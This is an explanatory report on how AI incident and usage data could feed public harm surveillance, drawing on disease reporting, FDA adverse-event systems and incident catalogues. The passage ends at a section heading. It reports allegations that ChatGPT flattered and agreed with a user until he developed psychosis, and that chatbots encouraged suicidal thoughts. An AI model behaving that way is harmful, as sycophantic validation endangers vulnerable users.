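# Public access to AI companies' incident and usage data for tracking harm

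## What AI companies record and what harm surveillance means

Companies that run AI systems keep records of how people use them and of what goes wrong. Public agencies need some of those records to learn how often the systems cause harm, whom they harm, and whether fixes have worked. Most of the records stay inside the companies. A few reach the authorities because a law requires a report, or because a company volunteers the information or refers a user to the police, and a few reach researchers. Other fields faced the same problem earlier, and doctors now notify health authorities of infectious diseases, drug makers report adverse reactions, and carmakers report defects.

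### One harm, four sets of records

The case of Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, shows how the evidence of a single harm can be scattered. This account comes from his lawyers' allegations, which are not court findings, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Irwin had no psychiatric history. In the spring of 2025, over long exchanges with ChatGPT, he came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. He had once sent the chatbot ten to twenty messages a day, but on 21 and 22 May he sent 1,460 in 48 hours. By the end of August he had spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals.

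OpenAI held the fullest record of the weeks before the first admission. It had the messages themselves and a "saved memories" file in which ChatGPT had stored notes on Irwin's mood and his recent breakup. In July it also received a message from his mother, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* covered the story. The medical file contained none of the conversations, as far as the complaint shows, but it recorded the outcome, an admission for mania and psychosis and a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". A crisis response team that visited the family reported that Irwin seemed manic, which it attributed to string theory and AI. His mother told ABC News that she saw him handcuffed in the driveway (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*).

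According to police in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in early August (Fortune, 2025). Four months later, his mother's heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions.

Irwin's records came together only because his mother obtained the transcripts and his lawyers sued. Doctors seldom see such transcripts. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of how patients use chatbots, describes cases in which clinicians knew about the chatbot but not what the patient had told it. The company holds the conversation but rarely learns the diagnosis.

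Searching hospital records across a whole region avoids part of this problem. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. That is about 7 in 10,000, but it is not a harm rate, because the search could find only what staff had written down and could not establish how many of the patients used chatbots at all. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, called the cases the tip of the iceberg, attributed part of their rise over time to more alert staff, and stressed that the study did not prove a causal link. The study has no figure for exposure, the amount of use over which harms could occur. The companies hold that figure.

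### Surveillance in the public health sense

Choi (2012), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance*, defines public health surveillance as the ongoing and systematic collection, analysis, interpretation and dissemination of health data for planning, carrying out and evaluating public health action. A single search of hospital files, however large, does not qualify because it is not ongoing. Harm surveillance for AI is the continuous collection and analysis of data on harms in a population so that someone can act on them, for example by withdrawing a model or warning psychiatrists about it.

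Epidemiologists have disagreed about whether surveillance includes acting on the data. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described it in 1963 as a continued watch over the distribution and trends of disease, which ended when the data reached those who needed them. Karel Raska, who ran the communicable disease division of the World Health Organization (WHO), counted control measures as part of surveillance. William Foege, a later CDC director, thought that nobody should spend resources on collecting data if no action follows. The disagreement matters for AI because an agency could receive incident reports without any power to order a repair, which would meet Langmuir's definition but fail Foege's test.

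"Surveillance" also has an older meaning, closer to the everyday one. According to *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the term's history, until the 1950s it meant monitoring a person exposed to a disease. Choi explains that the aim was to quarantine that person if symptoms appeared. Langmuir applied the word to populations instead of exposed individuals.

The two senses of surveillance differ in how the data is used, not in whether it is anonymous. *Strengthening Global Public Health Surveillance through Data and Benefit Sharing* explains that governments often collect surveillance data without each patient's consent, and that the justification depends on their using it only for public health. WHO (2017) accepts the collection of names in some circumstances, but Guideline 17 of its guidelines on surveillance ethics advises against sharing identifiable data with agencies likely to act against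 individuals. By that standard, a company's referral of an identified user to the police falls outside harm surveillance, even when it starts from a conversation log that is also used for harm surveillance. Data without names can still cause harm. WHO notes that during the HIV epidemic, published details about affected groups led to discrimination even where officials kept names confidential.

### What companies hold and who can see it

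Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the records a company holds depend on its place in the supply chain. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and provides the application, so one company holds the records. When someone uses Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that uses GPT-4, Duolingo receives usage data, and the company hosting the model also processes it. Some developers publish their model files for anyone to download, and a person who runs such a model at home may leave no log with any company.

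| Record | What it contains | Who outside can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident files | What happened, the cause, the severity, the repair | Authorities, for events that a reporting law covers; researchers whom the company admits |
| Near misses | Events that could have caused harm but did not | Almost nobody, though some laws cover a few |
| Misuse records | Attempts by users to use the system for a harmful purpose | Police, after a referral; the public, if the company publishes a summary |
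| User complaints | Reports from users, relatives and security researchers | The person who complained, and whomever they tell |
| Conversation logs | The text of exchanges and when they took place | The user; a court, in a lawsuit; researchers, if users donate their logs |
| Usage totals | Numbers of users and requests, by region, industry or purpose | Everyone, for the figures a company chooses to release |

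Microsoft's incident files show how detailed the first kind can be. Each one includes a description, the root cause, the steps engineers took, their discussion and a severity tag. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of them. Although several of the researchers were Microsoft employees or interns, company policy required the team to publish normalised numbers instead of the actual counts.

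Companies receive complaints only if users can find somewhere to send them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six explicitly described channels through which users can report problems, and eight described bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Companies may do more internally than they publish. Researchers sometimes obtain logs that are donated with the users' consent. Outsiders rely on substitutes for usage totals, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses or traffic estimates from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies directly for the volume of requests by industry and region. Those numbers would supply the exposure data that the Danish researchers lacked.

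### What "public access" can mean

Proposals for public access to these records run together access by an agency, access by vetted researchers, and publication.

Government agencies can get company data routinely and without publicity. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require data from businesses. The public sees only what the agency releases. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests and public safety have conflicted where governments have promised full confidentiality for monitoring products after sale.

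With researcher access, someone first vets the researcher and the project, and the researcher then publishes findings without the underlying records. The Danish study worked roughly this way, with a research team from the university and its hospital reading the notes and publishing the figure of 38 but not the notes themselves.

Publication opens a record to anyone, including competitors, who could use data on usage by industry to find gaps in a market, and attackers, who could learn from the details of an incident. It also lets a company choose which evidence to release. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had cut by 65 to 80% the responses that fell short of the company's own standard for users in distress, a figure that Steakin quotes.

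The right kind of access depends on the record. A company might share a conversation log about someone's breakdown with a vetted researcher but should never publish it. A monthly count of conversations identifies nobody, and the objections to publishing it are commercial.

### How companies detect incidents

A company records an incident when software flags it or a person reports it. Sidhu and colleagues describe the software as a series of layers. Filters and classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise prohibited or harmful content, screen messages and replies in real time. Slower classifiers then examine the flagged exchanges more thoroughly. Other monitors periodically search pooled logs for failures that real-time screening misses. Staff separate the false alarms from the genuine incidents and assign each incident a severity. Making the software more sensitive catches more incidents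 but can give staff more alerts than they can handle.

The Microsoft data give a rare measurement of what automated monitors miss. Chen and colleagues collected incidents from the company's generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors on the AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8% elsewhere. The researchers attribute much of this to immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service.

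Most of these incidents were not harms to users. Among the severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. The finding applies to harm only by inference, though harm is probably harder to detect than an outage. Software can detect an outage by counting failed requests. One Microsoft monitor, for example, raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. Irwin's messages all received replies, so that type of monitor would not have detected a problem. His lawyers allege that OpenAI could flag conversations for human review and that its systems never stopped one of his.

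The 38.3% is also a share of recorded incidents only, which exclude events that both monitors and people missed. It comes from one company, and monitoring may well have improved since early 2024. Even so, an agency that obtained all of a company's incident files would still have an incomplete count.

### What counts as an incident

Whether an event gets a file at all depends on the definition in use. The most widely shared one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

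- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* requires actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard". The EU AI Act likewise defines a "serious incident" mainly by actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm", and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, covers some events that increase a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt.

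Suppose a second user had sent as many messages as Irwin, with the same delusion, but a sister had taken the phone away in time for the user to sleep and recover. Under the OECD definition, that would be a hazard at most. The only trace would be a log much like Irwin's, with no hospital file, police report or news story. A definition limited to actual harm leaves out these events, which only the companies can see. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries build near misses into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The argument against including near misses is the workload for the companies that would write the reports and the officials who would read them.

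Requiring actual harm also means judging what caused it. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" broadens that judgement but does not remove it. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the published cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, treats the chatbot as one of several interacting influences and not the primary cause. Yet the OECD's own monitor of news reports has an entry on the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which justifies its classification by stating that chatbot use had directly led to worse illness and even suicides, a claim the Danish researchers had not made.

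Definitions also leave open what counts as one case. Irwin's lawyers point to an April 2025 update that OpenAI admitted made ChatGPT "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users. If that update harmed users, an engineer might open one incident file for the update, while a health agency would want one record for each person harmed.

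## Disease surveillance and the estimation of harm rates

Public health agencies define what counts as a case before they start counting. In the United States they use surveillance case definitions, which CDC describes as uniform criteria for classifying and counting cases consistently across the country. CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, a body of state disease specialists, revise the definitions together every year. The definitions are not meant for diagnosing patients. A person with the early rash of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, may need treatment at once and still not count as a case, because the blood test turns positive only later, as Kugeler, Earley and colleagues explain in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*.

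### How a case reaches the national count

CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* describes how disease cases reach health departments. When a doctor diagnoses a reportable disease or a laboratory confirms one, state or territorial law requires the doctor, hospital or laboratory to tell the health department. Staff there need the patient's identity to check that the patient gets effective treatment, offer tests and preventive care to anyone exposed, and trace the source of an outbreak.

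The department then removes the identifying details and notifies CDC. State law requires doctors to report, but states notify CDC voluntarily. According to CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?*, about 3,000 health departments gather the data and pass them to 60 state, territorial and other departments, which send CDC nearly 2.7 million cases a year. The national list has about 120 conditions, including some that do not spread from person to person, such as lead poisoning.

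Notifiable disease reporting depends on a diagnosis, but a parallel system, the National Syndromic Surveillance Program, tracks the reasons people go to hospital. Emergency departments and urgent care centres send health departments a de-identified record of each visit. According to CDC, the record includes the main complaint, diagnosis codes, patient characteristics and location. CDC's *About NSSP* reports that the program covers 85% of US emergency departments and that data are ready for analysis within 24 hours of a visit. The program also produces a weekly tracker of emergency visits for tick bites, which can show that a region's risk is rising before anyone there has tested positive for Lyme disease.

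Countries must in turn report to WHO under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on health threats that cross borders. Article 6, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event "may constitute" an international emergency. According to CDC, the assessment may take at most 48 hours. A reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, and WHO decides afterwards whether the event is an emergency.

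### Why counts mislead

Even this system produces misleading counts. States reported 62,551 cases of Lyme disease in 2022, 68.5% more than the 2017–2019 average of 37,118 a year. Kugeler and colleagues conclude that the increase probably reflects a new case definition and not a greater risk of infection. Before 2022, a case needed clinical information, and overstretched health departments often could not collect it. The new definition let departments in high-incidence areas count a case from a positive laboratory result alone. Massachusetts, whose own methods had kept most of its cases out of the national figures, went from 144 reported cases a year to 5,052 in 2022.

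Even the higher count of Lyme disease cases is far too low. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* puts reported cases at more than 80,000 a year and the number of people diagnosed and treated at perhaps 476,000. The larger figure comes from insurance claims and may be an overestimate. If both figures are right, about one case in six is reported.

Three quantities determine how many reports arrive:

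reports = exposure × harm rate × probability of being reported

Under-reporting is one minus the last term, so if one harm in ten produces a report, under-reporting is 90%. The invented figures below show how the terms combine for a chatbot over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 20 | none |
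| Harms | 2,000 | 4,000 | × 2 |
| Probability of being reported | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Reports | 200 | 600 | × 3 |

A newspaper could truthfully write that reports had tripled, even though the number of harms had only doubled and each conversation was exactly as risky as before. Report counts can also miss a real increase in risk. If exposure had stayed at 100 million and the harm rate had doubled, while a harder-to-find complaint form halved the chance of a report, the count would have stayed at 200.

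### Two public catalogues of AI incidents

The best-known counts of AI incidents come from two catalogues of news reports. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because aviation and nuclear power systematically recorded their failures and the AI industry did not. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what qualifies. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but they have not done so on the scale intended.

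By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated and larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues looked. It uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after a death can be recorded as a new event. The monitor also picks up stories about general patterns, such as coverage of the Danish study of psychiatric records.

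An event reaches either catalogue only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI played a part, records it, and gets the record to a person who reports it. The report must then be found and judged to fit the catalogue's definition. Mengesha and colleagues warn that biases at these stages multiply. If 70% of the harms reaching each of the six stages passed it, only about 12% would be catalogued. Some harms are also more likely to be missed than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may go viral, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news.

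### Estimating what no list contains

Two incomplete lists can yield an estimate of the total if their entries can be matched. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark them, return them to the lake, then catch more and see what share are marked. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to overlapping patient records.

Suppose that a company's files for one product and one year hold 200 incidents, that a public catalogue holds 150, and that 30 appear in both. The company therefore recorded 30 of the 150 public incidents, or 20%. If it also recorded 20% of all incidents, its 200 files are a fifth of the total, which must be about 1,000. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap and N for the total:

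N = n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the lists contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 appear in neither. Because the overlap is small, the estimated total of 1,000 has a range of roughly 700 to 1,250 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one is neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Lists from AI companies and the press would often break that assumption. OpenAI heard from Jacob Irwin's mother the day after the *Wall Street Journal* covered the case. If news stories regularly lead companies to open files, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. An overlap of 60 would give a total of 500. If a company settles claims on condition that the victims stay silent, the incidents in its files become less likely to reach the press, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. An overlap of 10 would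 give 3,000.

Independence can fail even when neither list influences the other, because some incidents are easier for everyone to see. The invented figures below have the same list lengths and overlap as before.

| | True number | Company list | Public list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic incidents | 40 | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| Quiet incidents | 3,360 | 168 | 120 | 6 |
| All incidents | 3,400 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

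For the bottom row, the formula still gives 1,000, although the true total is 3,400. When applied separately to the dramatic and the quiet incidents, it gives 40 and 3,360, which is correct. An analyst can therefore remove much of the error by sorting incidents by how visible they were, but this requires more detail than a total provides.

The two public catalogues draw on substantially overlapping sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so running the formula on them would give far too low a figure. A company's own file would make a much better second list. To match entries across the two lists, an agency would need dates, places and a shared definition of an incident, and removing identifying details makes matching harder.

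### Testing press reports against mandatory reports

Researchers lack company files, so they have tried to correct the public catalogues. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments with poor case counts relied on broad phases to decide what to do. It defines six phases for a type of AI incident. The table lists these phases and the number of months that the paper's rules assigned to each one for self-driving cars and for deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of real people.

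| Phase | Meaning | Self-driving cars (months) | Deepfakes (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incident on record, which does not prove there was none | 73 | 60 |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | 16 | 0 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A stable, high rate that controls have not reduced | 13 | 0 |
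| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and severity | 26 | 43 |
| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents under working controls | 0 | 0 |

The method starts with monthly counts from the AI Incident Database and adjusts them for late reporting. Where possible, it also divides the counts by a measure of exposure and adjusts for press attention, which the researchers estimate from Google searches. Fixed rules then assign each month to a phase according to how high the result is and whether it is rising.

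Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the press-based record of incidents can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles driven each year, with penalties for failing to do so. Abraham and colleagues treated the collision reports as the closest available measure of the truth and tested whether the press-based record matched them. The press-based record had at most four incidents in any month, while California received up to 22 collision reports.

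The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Shifting the press series to allow for late coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers count 85 shared months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

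The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk measure based on press reports rose slightly over the same period because coverage had surged.

The mismatch arises partly because the press-based series includes events outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A series limited to driverless collisions in California might have matched somewhat better, but it would still have been sparse, since 57% of the months in the full press record contain no incident.

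Miles driven change how the incident counts should be read. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Monthly counts stayed flat while the rate per mile declined. Abraham and colleagues infer that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The evidence for this is thin, because the decline in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.274) and the mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The mileage does show that car makers could supply a denominator for incident rates, which no AI company has to do for conversations.

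Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot assign phases from press reports alone but that informed people can. They read the incident reports for signs of changes in deployment and identified Cruise's arrival, which they date to June 2022, and its exit in October 2023. The nearest breaks in the mandatory California data came in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is loose. The researchers also had access to both data sets. An independent panel that had never seen the mandatory data would provide a stronger test.

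Reporting of deepfake incidents is not mandatory, and there is no measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven. As a substitute, the researchers counted the stars, or bookmarks, that users had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The exposure-adjusted measure rose to a higher level in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months.

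They call those months "endemic and unmitigated", although their own six-phase rules yield "endemic and mitigated", as the table shows. They chose the harsher label because they saw no proof that any outside measure had structurally reduced the risk. They also link the March 2022 step to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute a 2023 surge to Roop. When they changed their assumptions about how fast tools become obsolete, the step fell on dates between September 2021 and February 2022. All their checks showed a lasting rise around that time, but its exact date and cause remain uncertain.

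Abraham and colleagues say that their results describe patterns of reporting, not true incident rates, and they list several limits. Contributors to the database look harder for deepfakes when the subject is in the news, and adjusting for Google searches does not fully remove that effect. Early incidents are probably missing, which makes later ones look more exceptional. A demonstration video counts the same as a multi-million-dollar fraud. The boundaries between phases depend on interpretation, and for cars, moving one threshold shifts 26 of the 128 months between "mitigated" and "unmitigated".

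### Comparing two periods

Mengesha and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether harm per use rose or fell between two periods. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event is the harm, and over what time, then estimates total harm and exposure in each period. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use falls. If exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when harm per use also falls.

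Comparing two periods has an advantage over making a single estimate. If the probability that a harm is reported is the same in both periods, it cancels out, as does any other stable bias. In the invented chatbot example, that probability changed. Reports rose from two to three per million conversations, so comparing reports would have suggested that the harm rate had risen by half when it had not changed.

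The researchers' main example is US users who talked to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to the estimated US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly, which fell from about 60% of the time in 2024 to about 8% at the end of 2025. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

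Estimated harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the trend was classified as "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". But the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure only gives that share back, and the falling rate reflects OpenAI's grading of its own models. OpenAI had measured the share on conversations it described as challenging. The researchers acknowledge that applying one company's figures to its competitors could hide differences, particularly on the character platforms popular with teenagers.

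The press-based catalogues would not have been a substitute for the companies' data. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues found one matching individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of these were reports of physical self-harm, which is much rarer than a bad reply from an AI system.

The method includes a rule for giving up. If no combination of public sources supports an estimate, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. The researchers also decline to classify a trend when they cannot tell reliably whether harm or exposure grew faster. They did so in three of their worked examples:

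- For wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, they had a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies, but no inventory of searches by the state and local police who do most of them.
- For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, known data breaches fell from 117 to 50 in one annual data set, probably through changes in who contributed to it, and nobody knows the number of attempted attacks.
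- For deepfake investment scams in the United States, complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose by half, but no source counts the attempts.

Deliberate harms are especially hard to measure because attackers do not disclose what they do and few failed attempts are reported. The deepfake example is also hard to reconcile with the phase study, which classified deepfakes with some confidence. The two papers share three authors, including McGregor. The phase study covers every kind of deepfake incident and the example covers only one kind of fraud, but the papers also set different standards for measuring exposure. Abraham and colleagues accepted GitHub stars as a measure of how available the tools were. Mengesha and colleagues wanted the number of people scammers had approached, and would not identify a trend without it. The second standard is safer for a regulator deciding whether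 a harm is getting worse.

### What carries over to AI

Many disease surveillance methods would work for AI. A health department could keep identified reports locally and send de-identified ones to a national body. Emergency departments could flag visits in which a patient or relative mentions a chatbot, before anyone has determined the cause of the illness, though the Danish search showed that such a system finds only what staff write down. Agencies could also require exposure figures alongside incident reports. For chatbots, these would be usage totals, which only the companies hold.

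The duty to report chatbot harms would have to be assigned differently from the duty to report disease. Disease reporting relies on doctors and laboratories, who see the case and did not cause it. When a chatbot is involved, neither the doctor nor the company sees the whole case, as happened with Irwin.

No laboratory test can show that an AI system caused a harm, but disease surveillance does not always depend on such tests. The CDC defines some syndromes that have no confirmatory test, such as toxic shock syndrome, by clinical and other evidence. Tests can also mislead, since a positive result for Lyme disease can reflect an infection from years earlier. A definition of chatbot-related psychosis could combine a clinical finding, the timing of heavy use and the content of the chat logs, and could grade cases as probable or confirmed.

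The lack of an agreed case definition is the harder problem. Mengesha and colleagues gave raters the same catalogue entries and asked whether each one matched a written question. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56 among three raters for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 among four raters for harms involving chatbots. Those groups were tiny, but they shared a written definition, which hospitals and companies currently do not. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms, including accidents, hazards, misuse and adverse events. McGregor expects the wording and the thresholds to be politically difficult.

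Any first definition would also need revising. The Lyme disease definition has changed five times since 1991, and Kugeler and colleagues warn that the 2022 change rules out detailed comparison with earlier years. An AI agency that collected only annual totals would have the same problem after each revision, whereas keeping individual records would let it recount earlier cases under the new definition.

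## Adverse-event reporting for drugs and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps individual records of suspected harm from the products it regulates, and the companies that make those products file most of these records. That makes its system a closer model for AI than disease reporting is. An adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

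Congress built the system in response to disasters. In the 1930s, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug its maker had sold without safety tests. A 1938 law then required evidence of safety before sale, and 1962 amendments required drug companies to report adverse reactions, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

### From patient to database

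Suppose a patient's liver fails a month after they start a new drug. The patient, a relative or a doctor can report it to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, but none of them has to. If one of them tells the manufacturer instead, the company must by law report any serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills, endangers life, puts the patient in hospital or causes lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it. The 15 days start once the company has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event. The company must report even if it does not accept that the drug was to blame.

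The rules for devices are different. Reporting is mandatory for manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, and voluntary for health professionals, patients and consumers, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

| Reporter | Drugs | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and doctors | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Hospitals | Voluntary | Deaths and serious injuries, within 10 working days |
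| Manufacturers | Serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days; others in quarterly or annual reports | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days; 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action |

The device rules cover some near misses, because a malfunction that hurt nobody is still reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

The FDA codes drug reactions using the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, an international vocabulary that puts "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" under one heading. Device reports include a written account and two sets of codes, one for what went wrong with the device and another for what happened to the patient. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database will hold four records of it. Before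 publication, the agency removes trade secrets and the identities of patients and reporters.

The FDA used to process about 6 million adverse-event reports a year in seven databases, which cost $37 million a year to run. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. AEMS first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. Device reports, which number more than two million a year, were to follow by the end of May, but the search page of the old device database, MAUDE, was still online in July.

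Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the companies' reporting duties have not changed. But the FDA announced in May that it would stop supporting some device codes. Comparing counts by code across that date may cause the same problem as the revised definition of Lyme disease. AEMS also draws graphs and compares products, so Morgan Lewis expects more outsiders to misread the data.

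### Finding a signal

Reviewers can read a few alarming reports one by one, but they need a screening calculation to sort through millions. The usual one, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a product's reports that concern one reaction, such as liver failure, with the same share for all other products.

| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
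| The product | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | c = 200 | d = 19,800 | 20,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (30/1,000) / (200/20,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Liver failure makes up three times as large a share of this product's reports as it does of other products' reports. A common screening rule flags a signal when there are at least three cases, the ratio between the shares is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from chance, is at least 4. Here the ratio is 3 and the statistic is above 30, so liver failure counts as a signal for this product.

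The ratio is based on the share of the drug's reports that mention liver failure, here 30 in 1,000, so it does not measure how often users are harmed. It would be 3 whether ten thousand people took the drug or ten million. It can also change when the risk does not. If a scare about headaches brought in 1,000 extra headache reports for the drug, liver failure would account for 30 reports in 2,000 and the ratio would fall to 1.5. If a newspaper story about liver failure instead prompted 30 more people to report it, the ratio would rise to 5.8.

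Reports of liver failure in people taking a drug do not prove that the drug caused it, since doctors may prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers were already failing. *FDA AEMS*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, cites the FDA's disclaimer that a report does not by itself show that the product caused the event.

Device data have the same weakness. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a review of reports on devices that treat irregular heartbeats, found no record in MAUDE of how many procedures doctors had performed. Its figures therefore show the mix of reported problems but cannot be used to rank the catheters by risk.

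After detecting a signal, reviewers go back to the individual reports. They check whether the reaction began after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped the drug, and returned when the patient restarted it, and whether another illness explains it better. They can also look for the same pattern in insurers' and hospitals' records through Sentinel, the FDA's query system. The agency publishes a running list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and may then change a label, restrict a product or take no action.

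### How much goes unreported

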